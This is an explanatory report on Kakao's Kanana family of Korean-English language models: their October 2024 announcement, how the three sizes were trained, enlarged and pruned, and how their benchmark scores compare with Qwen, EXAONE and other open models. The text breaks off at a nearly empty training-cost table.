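# Kakao's Kanana language models: the October 2024 announcement and the lineup

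## What Kakao announced in October 2024

In October 2024, the South Korean internet company Kakao, best known for its messaging app, introduced a family of AI models called Kanana at if(kakao), its yearly developer conference. The three core language models, from largest to smallest, are Kanana Flag, Kanana Essence and Kanana Nano. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write. Kakao promoted the models as performing well for their size, having an advantage in Korean, and costing little enough for everyday use in its own services.

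Kakao (2024) wrote in its press release that the whole group would use the name Kanana for its main AI models, new AI services and internal AI teams. The name therefore also covers a chat assistant, which Kakao unveiled at the same conference and calls an "AI mate", and teams such as Kanana X and Kanana Alpha. In this report, Kanana on its own means the models. Kakao explains the word as a blend of "Kakao", "native" and "natural". Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils New AI Brand 'Kanana'... Aiming for Hyper-Personalized Services* (2024) instead explains it as "the AI that is most like me", which fits the assistant better than a language model.

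### Kakao before the conference

The messaging app KakaoTalk reaches nearly everyone in South Korea. Kakao (2025) counted 48.95 million monthly users in the country in December 2024, and Jeong (2024), in *Kakao to launch AI messenger service Kanana in H1 2025*, puts its reach at more than 95% of the population. Kakao and its affiliates run payments, taxis, music, comics and games around the app. A new AI feature in KakaoTalk would have a huge audience from the first day, but it would also be very expensive to run, because every answer from a language model takes computing power.

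Kakao had a poor reputation in language models. It was usually compared with Naver, its main domestic rival, which was developing its own large models in pursuit of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country builds and controls itself. Kakao had released a Korean model, KoGPT, in 2021, following the design of OpenAI's GPT-3, but according to Jeong it failed to impress the market. Kakao then developed a successor, KoGPT 2.0, and planned to release it in October 2023, but repeatedly postponed the release and never went ahead with it. Asia Business Daily's *Lagging Kakao Bets on 'Conversational AI' for Breakthrough in LLM* (2024) attributes this partly to legal troubles across the group, and adds that Kakao cancelled its 2023 conference while under emergency management. The company's founder was in detention by the time of the 2024 event.

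Kakao also reorganised its AI work that year. In May 2024 it absorbed Kakao Brain, its AI research subsidiary, and in June it launched a new unit under the Kanana name, which gathered teams from around the company. (The legal path was less direct. The research business went to headquarters, while the group's annual technology ethics report, Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), records that Kakao Brain as a company merged into an affiliate, DKTechin.)

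Kakao presented Kanana on stage in October 2024, although early that month the Korean press still expected KoGPT 2.0. Kakao later ran a series on its technology blog about developing the Kanana language model "from scratch", which suggests that Kanana is not KoGPT 2.0 renamed.

### 22 October: the brand and the three sizes

Kakao's if(kakaoAI)2024 conference ran from 22 to 24 October at the company's AI campus in Yongin, south of Seoul. Nearly half of its 94 sessions dealt with AI. Chief executive Shina Chung opened it with a keynote that introduced the Kanana brand and divided the language models by size into Flag, Essence and Nano. She emphasized the two smaller models, Essence and Nano, which Kakao said offered "globally competitive performance" and would go into its major services. In its press release, Kakao mentioned no such plan for Flag and described all the models as still in development.

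Much of the keynote covered broader uses of AI. Chung mentioned gift recommendations, advertising, a system against abuse on KakaoTalk, and plans for autonomous taxis and personalised financial products. Sang-ho Lee, the head of Kanana X, then presented the assistant, which Kakao intended to release as an app separate from KakaoTalk.

Kakao's shares fell 5.2% that day, to 37,350 won. Daum's *Kakao introduces its first ever AI assistant Kanana* (2024) attributes the fall to investors' doubts that the new app could compete with KakaoTalk and to a lack of significant innovation in the announcement. Neither reason has much to do with the language models, which Kakao did not describe in detail until the next day.

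### The Kakao AI Safety Initiative

Chung also used the keynote to present the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, a set of internal rules for managing the risks of AI systems. The rules cover design, development, testing, deployment, monitoring and updates. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024) dates the announcement to 23 October, a day after the keynote, and lists three elements: ethical principles, a risk management cycle, and a chain of decision-making.

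The principles come from guidelines that the Kakao group published in March 2023, which originally had nine principles on matters such as inclusiveness, transparency, privacy and user protection. In the autumn of 2024 Kakao added a tenth, which commits the group to preventing people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy or suffer physical, mental or social harm. That same autumn, Kakao was promoting an assistant that Chung wanted to become a user's closest friend, according to Daum's *Kakao's AI service Kanana aims for 'next KakaoTalk'* (2024).

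In each cycle, which Kakao repeats throughout a system's life, it identifies a risk, assesses it and responds to it. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* sorts risks by source. Technical risks come from the AI and ethical risks from people, and the scope includes harm from carelessness and honest mistakes. Kakao sorts the risks because each kind needs its own form of assessment before the company can rank them and decide which to deal with first.

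Kakao's AI Safety team, founded in April 2024, runs the cycle and reports the results. A company-wide risk committee reviews them and decides which questions to send to senior management. Senior management gives final approval for a model's release.

All three levels are inside Kakao, and the lowest, AI Safety, belongs to Kanana X, the organisation in charge of Kakao's AI services. Lee, who presented the assistant on stage, also chaired the group's committee on technology ethics. A safety team close to the developers whose work it checks can catch problems early, and Kakao describes a procedure in which legal, security and privacy staff comment on a service before the safety team gives its final opinion. But any independence in the process has to come from the risk committee and management, and in its descriptions of the initiative, Kakao doesn't specify a test result or level of risk that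 would prevent a model's release.

Alongside the procedures, from October 2024 Kakao was developing Safeguard by Kanana, a software filter that blocks inappropriate requests from users and inappropriate answers from a model. Kakao designed it to take account of the conversation and of circumstances particular to Korea, and to be adapted to each new service.

### 23 October: ten models

A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. A token is the piece of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads and predicts. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction model is a base model trained further to answer requests, and is the kind people talk to. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge in English, KMMLU does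 the same in Korean, and HAE-RAE tests knowledge about Korea.

The second day's keynote had three speakers. Chief technology officer Gue-don Jung talked about bringing AI into Kakao's own work, and Ty McKercher of the chip maker Nvidia about the two companies' partnership. Byung-hak Kim, the head of Kanana Alpha, presented the models. There were ten, as Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils 10 AI Models... "LLM Optimized for Services"* (2024) reported:

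| Type | Number | Names in the report | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Kanana Flag, Kanana Essence, Kanana Nano | Text |
| Multimodal language | 3 | Kanana-o | Several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound |
| Image and video generation | 2 | None | Pictures and video from text, images or profile photos |
| Speech | 2 | None | Speech |

Of the seven models outside the language lineup, only Kanana-o is named in that report. Kakao later described a model that creates profile images in its blog series on the family, presumably one of the two image and video models. In a press release of 1 May 2025, Kakao (2025) also named an audio language model, Kanana-a, which may or may not have been among the ten.

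Kanana-o processes different kinds of data in a single model. Older systems join separate models, such as one for recognising speech and another for text, and each hand-over between them takes time. Kakao said that Kanana-o answered any question in 1.6 seconds on average, and that it would develop towards live conversation about whatever a user's phone camera was pointing at. The figure is hard to judge because Asia Business Daily does not give the hardware or the length of the answers, or say whether 1.6 seconds is the wait for the first word or for the whole reply.

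Of the three language models, Flag was the flagship and Nano was the "ultra-light" model, a size that can suit a phone. Essence, the middle model, was the core of the lineup and was meant to combine high performance with low cost. Kakao claimed that Essence performed as well as global models of similar size and had a clear advantage in Korean.

The claim is modest by the standards of AI launches, and plausible, since a company that trains with Korean in mind ought to do better in Korean than foreign companies that treat it as one language among many. Nobody outside Kakao could check it in October 2024. The press release and the newspaper reports from the two days don't name the "global models" in the comparison or give any benchmark scores. They also give no parameter counts for the three models, so "similar size" has no definite meaning. Kakao's Kanana LLM Team first made the sizes public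 in February 2025 in a technical report, *Kanana* (2025), which lists 32.5 billion parameters for Flag, 9.8 billion for Essence and 2.1 billion for Nano.

Kakao had a simpler reason to hold back numbers for Flag, its top model, because it announced the model about two months before it was finished. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Also Joins Open Source AI... Releases Lightweight Model 'Kanana Nano'* (2025) reports that Flag completed its training only at the end of 2024, which completed the lineup announced at the conference. This fits Chung's keynote, in which his promises about performance and use concerned Essence and Nano.

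### Mixing Kanana with outside models

Kakao's flagship was unfinished, but this mattered less than it would have to a company that sells access to its best model, because Kakao had decided not to compete on size. Chung spoke of a contest of capital "worth tens of trillions" and said that Kakao wanted the most practical solution for its users, without dropping out of model development. Kim said that a language model must perform well, be cost-efficient, and be able to solve the problems that come up in services.

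In practice, Kakao would choose models separately for each service. It would select or combine the models that did best at individual abilities, such as reasoning, comprehension and mathematics. If two models performed about equally well, it would use the cheaper one. The candidates included open-source models and models from other companies, Korean and foreign.

An improvement that few users would notice does not justify much extra computing when a service has tens of millions of users. Most requests in a messaging app, such as summarising a chat or making a message politer, do not need the strongest model available. Kakao was already weighing cost against performance before it chose the Kanana name. Asia Business Daily reports that the company had tested models with 6, 13, 25 and 65 billion parameters in search of a cost-effective one. Flag ended up half the size of the largest of these.

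Kakao's stated reasons for training its own models were cost and the Korean language, but these reasons could stop applying. Under its own policy, Kakao should prefer an outside model that does the same job for less. Kanana therefore had no guaranteed place in Kakao's services, where its competitors included free models that other companies had spent far more to train.

The group was soon using outside models openly. In November 2024 its cloud affiliate, Kakao Enterprise, amended its privacy policy to cover personal data that OpenAI processes on its behalf, and by December the affiliate's technology chief was describing "AI model orchestration" as a group strategy. Kakao planned to use Kanana models in the Kanana assistant but reserved the right to combine them with other models depending on the service, so a service's name does not show which model produces its answers.

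## How the three language models were built

Kakao built all three models from two that it had trained from scratch, with 8 billion and 26.8 billion parameters. It expanded the larger model into Flag and the smaller one into Essence, and it also cut the smaller one down to make Nano. The February 2025 technical report, *Kanana*, gives test scores before and after most of these steps.

### The six tests

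The averages in the report are plain means of scores on six tests:

- MMLU covers 57 subjects, in English. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) puts expert accuracy at about 89.8%. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%.
- KMMLU is the Korean counterpart of MMLU, but not a translation of it. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *KMMLU*, took its 35,030 questions from original Korean exams, many of them for professional licences. They treat 80% as roughly the minimum for a human expert. Guessing gives 25%.
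- HAE-RAE has about 1,500 questions on Korean vocabulary, history, culture and reading. Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *HAE-RAE Bench*, took some from a television quiz on difficult words and wrote others about Korean pop music and drama. They wanted a test on which knowledge learned from English would be of little use.
- HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems. People wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because models had already seen solutions to most public problems. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks, 7.7 per problem on average.
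- MBPP also tests programming, with short, basic tasks in the language Python.
- GSM8K tests arithmetic and reasoning with school-level word problems.

The first three of the six tests are multiple choice. Kakao counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so even a base model that has never learned to reply to questions can be tested. Only two of the six tests are in Korean, so the average can rise through gains in programming and mathematics alone.

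### A borrowed design

Kakao used the architecture of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It did not use Llama 3's trained parameters or train on text generated by Llama 3. The description "from scratch" therefore applies only to Kanana's training. Kakao reused an existing design so that it could concentrate on improving the data.

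Llama 3's tokenizer was an odd choice for a company that wanted to process Korean inexpensively. Each token takes a fixed amount of computation, and a tokenizer made mostly for other languages splits Korean words into more tokens. Son and colleagues found that Llama 2's tokenizer needed 6.3 tokens per word of the HAE-RAE test, against 3.0 for a Korean model's tokenizer. Llama 3's newer tokenizer still left plenty of room for improvement. Kakao trained its own tokenizer for the next generation, Kanana-2, and *kanana 2 30b a3b thinking*, a description Kakao published with one of those models, reports a gain of more than 30% in efficiency for Korean.

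### The training data

Kakao collected 3 trillion tokens of publicly available data, mainly in English and Korean. The data came from web pages in both languages, academic papers, encyclopedias, computer code, and examples of instructions with answers. None of it came from Kakao's own products or services, so it included no KakaoTalk messages.

Some of the ready-made public collections were of poor quality. In one copy of the Korean Wikipedia article on the Coriolis effect, for example, the equations were missing and only full stops remained. Kakao went back to sources such as Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv and extracted the text again. It also removed duplicates from the web pages, anonymised personal information, and kept only code whose licence clearly allowed free use.

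Kakao then selected the better web pages using classifiers, small programs that sort texts by quality. For English, it used an existing one from an open data project called DCLM. It found no good public equivalent for Korean, so it followed a published method to train one to recognise educational text. The first version rejected nearly everything, which left too few educational pages to learn from. Kakao added the educational pages from each round to the training examples for the next, repeating this until the classifier had a better balance.

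To test the result, Kakao continued training Llama 3 8B on 25 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, varying the quality of each half. FineWeb 2, in the table, is a large public web collection that Kakao used for comparison.

| English half | Korean half | MMLU | KMMLU | HAE-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 65.14 | 40.29 | 61.23 |
| Random | FineWeb 2 | 64.16 | 41.02 | 70.39 |
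| Random | Kakao, unfiltered | 63.59 | 41.41 | 71.31 |
| Random | Kakao, filtered | 63.47 | 43.60 | 74.89 |
| High quality | FineWeb 2 | 65.36 | 41.78 | 71.22 |
| High quality | Kakao, unfiltered | 64.80 | 41.96 | 72.59 |
| High quality | Kakao, filtered | 65.40 | 44.19 | 75.99 |

Much of the improvement on HAE-RAE came from adding Korean text of any kind. Using the filter to discard some text then added about 2.2 points on KMMLU and 3.5 on HAE-RAE.

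With the Korean data unchanged, better English data raised KMMLU scores by 0.55 to 0.76 points and HAE-RAE scores by 0.83 to 1.28. The gains are small, and one point on HAE-RAE is only about 15 questions, but they appear in all six comparisons. The HAE-RAE gains are a little surprising because that test was designed to measure knowledge of Korean language and culture. Kakao concluded that knowledge from English transfers to Korean, so a company short of good Korean text should be strict about its quality and get much of the model's general knowledge from English.

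### Training in two stages

Kakao trained the 8B model in two stages, first on 2.7 trillion tokens of varied, moderate-quality data and then on 300 billion tokens of higher-quality data. It ran short trials with candidate datasets to choose the mixture for the second stage, and used the same mixture for the 26.8B model without repeating the trials.

The table shows the steps from these two starting points to the base models in the final lineup. It also includes a 4.5B model that Kakao made as an intermediate step toward Nano, and a 2.1B model that Kakao trained from scratch for comparison.

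| Model | Average | KMMLU | HAE-RAE | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8B, first stage | 58.32 | 54.26 | 84.97 | 73.38 | 57.77 | 32.32 | 47.20 |
| 26.8B, second stage | 67.01 | 59.04 | 88.45 | 74.27 | 67.48 | 51.22 | 61.60 |
| Flag 32.5B | 69.15 | 62.10 | 90.47 | 77.68 | 70.05 | 51.22 | 63.40 |
| 8B, first stage | 46.81 | 45.51 | 77.27 | 63.48 | 35.03 | 23.78 | 35.80 |
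| 8B, second stage | 57.44 | 48.30 | 83.41 | 64.22 | 57.09 | 40.24 | 51.40 |
| Essence 9.8B | 60.10 | 50.57 | 84.97 | 67.61 | 63.61 | 40.24 | 53.60 |
| 4.5B, cut from 8B | 55.13 | 48.09 | 82.58 | 59.74 | 57.01 | 34.76 | 48.60 |
| Nano 2.1B, cut from 4.5B | 50.06 | 44.80 | 77.09 | 54.83 | 46.32 | 31.10 | 46.20 |
| 2.1B from scratch | 43.13 | 36.61 | 68.74 | 50.66 | 36.69 | 24.45 | 41.60 |

The second stage used a tenth of the tokens and raised the 8B model's average score by more than 10 points. About 85% of that rise came from programming and mathematics. Scores for English knowledge hardly changed, and the KMMLU score rose by less than 3 points. One likely reason is that Kakao added instruction data near the end of this training, and such data resembles the tests in form. Kakao did remove material that overlapped with the tests. The 26.8B model improved in much the same way, which suggests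 that a company can search for a good data mixture on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

### Adding layers: Essence and Flag

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each taking the output of the one below. Depth up-scaling adds layers to the stack by reusing ones that have already been trained. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) developed the method at the South Korean company Upstage, and Kakao cites their paper, *SOLAR 10.7B*, for it.

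They copied a 32-layer model, removed the last 8 layers from the original and the first 8 from the copy, and stacked the copy's remaining 24 layers on top of the original's. The resulting model had 48 layers. In general, removing m layers from each of two copies of an n-layer model and stacking what remains gives 2 × (n − m) layers.

Stacking two complete copies would be simpler, but then layer 32 would pass its output to layer 1, which has only ever received raw text. With the cuts, layer 24 passes its output to layer 9, a smaller mismatch that further training can repair sooner. The enlarged model at first performs worse than the one it came from. Kim and colleagues found that it recovered quickly once training resumed, and they think this is because the mismatch is confined to the join.

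Kakao enlarged both models by a little over a fifth, a smaller proportional increase than SOLAR's. Essence grew from 8B to 9.8B parameters and Flag from 26.8B to 32.5B. Kakao then trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half from the first-stage mixture and half from the second. The average score rose by 2.66 points for Essence and 2.14 for Flag. Scores improved on every test except HumanEval, where they did not change.

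Kakao credits the improvement to the additional layers. However, Essence and Flag had also trained on 200 billion tokens that the smaller models had not seen, and the report includes no comparison with an 8B or 26.8B model that simply trained for longer. Some of the improvement would probably have come from the extra training alone. The results do show that the whole procedure worked, and that Kakao could get a larger model without training one from scratch.

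### Cutting down: Nano

Kakao made Nano by shrinking a larger model with a method called Minitron, which combines pruning and distillation. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) developed the method at the chip maker Nvidia and described it in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, where they used it to cut a 15B model to 8B and 4B.

Pruning requires a way of telling which parts of a model matter least. Muralidharan and colleagues ran 1,024 sample texts through the model and recorded how strongly each part responded. They scored attention heads, which relate the words of a text to one another; neurons, the small units inside each layer; and embedding channels, the individual numbers in the list that represents each token as it passes through the model. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, describes parts with consistently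 weak responses as the first candidates for removal. The scoring needs few computing resources because the model only has to read the samples. Older methods also calculate how a change in each part would affect the model's errors, which takes far more memory.

Kakao changed some details of the scoring and tested the changes on a 1.3B model, which it trained briefly each time. Two details were essential. The first was adding up a part's scores across all layers. Without this step, the average fell from 36.41 to 13.81. The second was removing the same number of attention heads from every group. In Llama 3's design, the heads in a group share some of their information, and removing them evenly kept the remaining heads matched with the right information. When Kakao ignored the groups, the average fell to 20.13.

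Pruning damages a model, so it needs more training afterwards. In distillation, the pruned model, called the student, is trained to imitate a larger model, called the teacher. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next in a text, but the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student gets more information from the same text. Kakao's only objective in this training was to bring the student's probabilities as close as possible to the teacher's. It measured the gap in the usual way, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's.

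Kakao shrank the 8B model to 2.1B in two steps, because removing too much at once seriously damages a model. It first pruned the 8B model to 4.5B and distilled it, then pruned the 4.5B model to 2.1B and distilled again. The 8B model was the teacher both times. The 4.5B model kept almost all of the 8B model's ability on KMMLU and GSM8K at little more than half the size. Most of the loss came in the step to 2.1B, when the GSM8K score fell by nearly 11 points.

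Nano still did much better than the 2.1B model that Kakao trained from scratch with the same architecture. *Kanana* reports that Nano averaged 50.06 after 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other model averaged 43.13 after 3 trillion. The largest differences were in mathematics and on the two Korean tests. The comparison somewhat overstates Nano's advantage, since the 0.3 trillion excludes the tokens used to train its teacher, the 8B model. But Kakao needed that model for Essence anyway, so the advantage still holds for a company that wants several sizes.

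The method has a limit, since the smallest model in the series, with 192 million parameters, scored 26.11 on MMLU and 19.71 on HAE-RAE, about what guessing would give. While working on these smaller models, Kakao also found stronger support for its idea about English. When it distilled a 1.3B model on 25 billion tokens with a larger share of general English text, KMMLU rose from 26.65 to 33.90 and HAE-RAE from 49.77 to 62.42, many times the effect in the Llama 3 experiment. Kakao continued to use stepwise pruning, and according to *kanana 2 1.3b base*, that later model was made from a 3B one.

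### From base model to assistant

Up to this point Kakao had only base models. To turn them into instruction models, it collected 1.2 million examples in English and Korean, with prompts from public datasets and from human contributors:

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Code | 492,000 |
| Mathematics | 260,000 |
| Following instructions | 230,000 |
| General chat | 120,000 |
| Safety | 96,000 |

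The safety examples, 8% of the total, deal with ethics, privacy, toxic language and bias. Their effect is unknown because the technical report includes no safety tests, although Kakao had presented its safety initiative at the same conference as the models.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers. Kakao left out one subject at a time to see what each contributed. Without the mathematics examples, scores on the two mathematics tests fell by about 40%, while other abilities stayed roughly the same or improved slightly. Removing the code or instruction-following examples likewise lowered performance mainly in that subject. Kakao therefore kept all the examples, though it did not test removing the safety ones.

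Next, Kakao trained a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of an answer. It learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The training assumed that the chance of preferring answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so only the difference between the scores matters. Kakao trained several reward models, used each to choose the best of a number of answers, and kept the one whose choices were rated highest by the judge that a benchmark uses for grading. This is an efficient way to raise benchmark scores, but it makes good results on similar benchmarks weaker evidence of how users would rate the language models.

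The last step, preference optimization, had an offline and an online part. In the offline part, Kakao trained the model on existing pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the online part, the model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and Kakao trained the model on the results. Online training has the advantage that the model learns from the kind of answer it actually gives.

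Both parts need a reference model to limit how far the model in training changes. Some developers replace the reference with the newest version after each round. Kakao tried this and found that answers kept getting longer, so it used the model from the end of the offline part as the reference throughout.

In one example from the report, a user asks for four dates in a different format. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote a program to convert them, but after the online part of training it gave the converted dates directly. On the whole, the extra training taught the models to use what they knew and added little knowledge. Flag's GSM8K score rose from 70.05 for the base model to 84.08 for the instruction model, while its KMMLU score barely changed, from 62.10 to 62.08.

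### Versions for particular jobs

Kakao also adapted the models for tasks its services were likely to need. One version of Nano turned texts into lists of numbers so that software could search them by meaning. Two other versions did work that a company might otherwise pay OpenAI to do, and Kakao compared both with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

The first was a version of Essence for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. The main risk is that the model adds information that isn't in the documents. Kakao generated questions and answers from good documents in both languages, removed answers the documents didn't support, and trained Essence on the rest. For Korean, Kakao had to write its own test, with 115 examples. The score for staying close to the documents rose from 32.63 to 65.33, but the score for helpfulness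 fell from 55.86 to 52.67.

Kakao then merged this version with the ordinary instruction model. Helpfulness recovered to 57.32, but accuracy to the documents fell to 57.38, which Kakao says is 91.4% of GPT-4o's score. If so, GPT-4o scored about 63, and the version before merging had beaten it. Giving up some accuracy for more useful answers seems sensible for a consumer service, although 115 examples are too few to be confident in a difference of a few points.

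The other version handled function calling, in which a model has a program do something, such as fetch the day's headlines, and fills in the details the program needs. Kakao built it on the 8B model, which is not one of the three named sizes. For training, Kakao translated two English collections of examples into Korean and added its own from business use. On Kakao's Korean test, the model was right 88% of the time on single requests and 89% in longer conversations, where it sometimes had to ask for missing information or recognise that no available function would help. GPT-4o scored 93% and 95%. Kakao argued that a smaller model with the right training may be more economical for a narrow task, even when a larger one is more accurate.

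## What the published scores and costs show

Kakao published its technical report, *Kanana*, and released the Nano models on 27 February 2025. In an accompanying notice, Kakao claimed "global top-level performance in Korean and English" and training costs less than half those of similar-sized models. *Kanana* describes the English performance only as "competitive". The scores below show how the models compared in early 2025, and companies have released far stronger ones since.

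Kakao compared Kanana mainly with open models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen2.5 from China's Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from Meta, and EXAONE 3.5 from South Korea's LG. EXAONE is the closest rival because it is also bilingual and comes in three similar sizes. According to LG's *생성형 AI ‘엑사원’ 4개월 만에 새 버전 공개* (2024), EXAONE 3.5 came out on 9 December 2024, nearly seven weeks after Kakao's conference, so Kakao could not have taken it into account in its October claims.

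### Korean

LogicKor and KoMT-Bench test Korean conversation, and GPT-4o scores the answers out of 10. LG did not release base models, so the base columns show its instruction models.

| Model | KMMLU, base | HAE-RAE, base | KMMLU, instruction | LogicKor | KoMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag 32.5B | 62.10 | 90.47 | 64.19 | 9.524 | 8.058 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.15 | 75.16 | 59.37 | 8.988 | 7.847 |
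| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 46.36 | 82.22 | 55.44 | 9.202 | 7.907 |
| Kanana Essence 9.8B | 50.57 | 84.97 | 50.76 | 8.964 | 7.706 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.68 | 67.46 | 46.87 | 7.952 | 6.808 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 45.30 | 77.54 | 52.09 | 9.357 | 8.013 |
| Kanana Nano 2.1B | 44.80 | 77.09 | 38.51 | 7.964 | 5.857 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.28 | 61.32 | 38.33 | 6.488 | 5.274 |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 43.58 | 68.65 | 14.27 | 8.941 | 7.223 |

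Kanana's clearest advantage is in knowledge about Korea. On HAE-RAE, Flag scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B and nearly 10 points higher than Qwen2.5 72B, a model more than twice its size. Even Nano scored higher than Qwen2.5 32B.

The advantage is much smaller on the general subjects of KMMLU. The base version of Flag is a point behind Qwen2.5 32B, but the instruction version is almost 5 points ahead. Part of this reversal comes from Kakao having the instruction models write out their reasoning before answering. When Kakao tested them the way it tested the base models, Flag scored 62.08 and Qwen 61.20. The two seem to have about the same knowledge, but Flag applies it better when reasoning in Korean. Flag's lead may also be smaller than Kakao's table suggests. In *EXAONE 3.5* (2024), LG AI Research also let the models reason first and measured 62.1 for Qwen, although with different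 prompts.

Flag came first in its size group on both tests of Korean conversation, KoMT-Bench and LogicKor. Its lead over EXAONE on KoMT-Bench is too small to mean much, since LG measured 8.05 for its own model with the same judge. Essence came second to an EXAONE model with 2 billion fewer parameters, and Nano came second to EXAONE by a wide margin. LG created KoMT-Bench, so the test might favour LG's models, but the Essence and Nano groups have the same order on LogicKor.

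In October, Kakao claimed that Essence matched "global models" of similar size and had a clear advantage in Korean. The scores support the Korean claim well against the foreign models. Essence scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on both conversation tests and on HAE-RAE. Within two months, however, it no longer had the best Korean conversation scores among models of its size.

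Nano's apparent first place on KMMLU among small instruction models is doubtful. EXAONE 3.5 2.4B scored 14.27, Gemma 2 2B 6.99 and Llama 3.2 3B 3.07, all below the 25 expected from guessing. Kakao's prompt told the models to finish with a fixed Korean sentence giving the answer, and these models probably often failed to do so. LG measured 45.8 for the same EXAONE model with its own prompt. With Kakao's base-model method, which doesn't depend on how an answer is worded, the instruction version of Nano scored 42.92, EXAONE's 43.58 and Qwen2.5 3B's 44.51. Nano therefore still did well, roughly matching two slightly larger models.

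The search version of Nano did better. It scored highest on all eight Korean tasks among models adapted in the same way, averaging 65.00 to Qwen2.5 3B's 62.10. In English it averaged 51.56, behind Qwen2.5 3B at 54.00 and Llama 3.2 3B at 53.28.

### English, programming and mathematics

The next table covers only instruction models. MT-Bench tests conversation in English and is also scored out of 10. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval, and MATH consists of competition problems, which are much harder than those in GSM8K.

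| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag 32.5B | 81.08 | 8.356 | 77.44 | 90.83 | 57.82 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.40 | 8.331 | 82.32 | 95.30 | 81.90 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 78.30 | 8.375 | 78.66 | 93.56 | 76.80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.01 | 8.088 | 70.12 | 91.05 | 53.80 |
| Kanana Essence 9.8B | 70.64 | 7.769 | 72.56 | 84.91 | 42.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.23 | 7.625 | 73.78 | 91.58 | 75.22 |
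| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 72.62 | 8.213 | 79.27 | 89.99 | 73.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.47 | 7.633 | 59.76 | 87.72 | 48.10 |
| Kanana Nano 2.1B | 52.48 | 6.400 | 63.41 | 72.32 | 29.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69.18 | 6.969 | 67.68 | 84.00 | 65.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 63.19 | 7.919 | 70.73 | 83.78 | 64.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.69 | 7.225 | 35.37 | 49.81 | 21.68 |

"Competitive" fairly describes Flag's English. It came second to Qwen on MMLU and first in its group on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions. On MT-Bench, Flag, Qwen and EXAONE are effectively tied, because their scores in Kakao's table differ by less than Kakao's and LG's scores for the same model. LG used the same version of GPT-4o as judge and measured 8.49 for Qwen and 8.51 for EXAONE.

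The description fits the smaller models less well. Essence has the lowest MMLU score of the four models in its part of the table, though it does better in conversation. Nano has the lowest MMLU and MT-Bench scores in its part. When Kakao compared base models, even the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B beat Nano on MMLU, 60.86 to 54.83.

Kakao also made a mistake in Flag's favour. The text of *Kanana* states that the base version of Flag outperforms Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU and KMMLU. The accompanying table shows Flag ahead on KMMLU, with 62.10 against 53.00, but behind on MMLU, with 77.68 against 78.93. That MMLU score is still impressive for a model less than half the size of Llama.

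In programming, Flag was close to EXAONE and somewhat behind Qwen. Its main weakness was mathematics. On MATH, it scored 24 points below Qwen2.5 32B and also trailed Qwen2.5 3B and EXAONE 3.5 2.4B, models less than a tenth of its size. Kakao acknowledged this in the report's conclusion, along with the limitations of its small models, and planned to improve the data.

When the report came out, Asia Business Daily quoted Byung-hak Kim comparing the lineup to Llama and Gemma. The comparison was favourable because it left out Qwen. The base version of Flag averaged 69.15 on the six main tests, against 64.32 for Gemma 2 27B and 71.20 for Qwen2.5 32B. Flag came close to Qwen largely because of its HAE-RAE score. Without that test, Flag averages 64.89 and Qwen 70.41.

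### The cost of training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Kakao estimated training costs with a standard formula:

FLOPs = 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and triples the total to about six.

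Kakao trained Flag in two parts, first as a 26.8B model on 3 trillion tokens and then, after adding layers, as a 32.5B model on another 0.2 trillion:

- 6 × 26.8 billion × 3 trillion = 4.82 × 10²³
- 6 × 32.5 billion × 0.2 trillion = 0.39 × 10²³

The total is about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The same calculation for Essence gives 1.6 × 10²³. The table compares these totals with those of other models. The token counts come from *Kanana*, except the count for Yi 1.5 34B, which comes from *EXAONE 3.5*. Kakao left Yi, a Chinese model, out of its comparison.

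| Model | Training tokens | FLOPs | Saving by Flag or Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Flag** | 3.2 trillion | 5.2 × 10²³ | |
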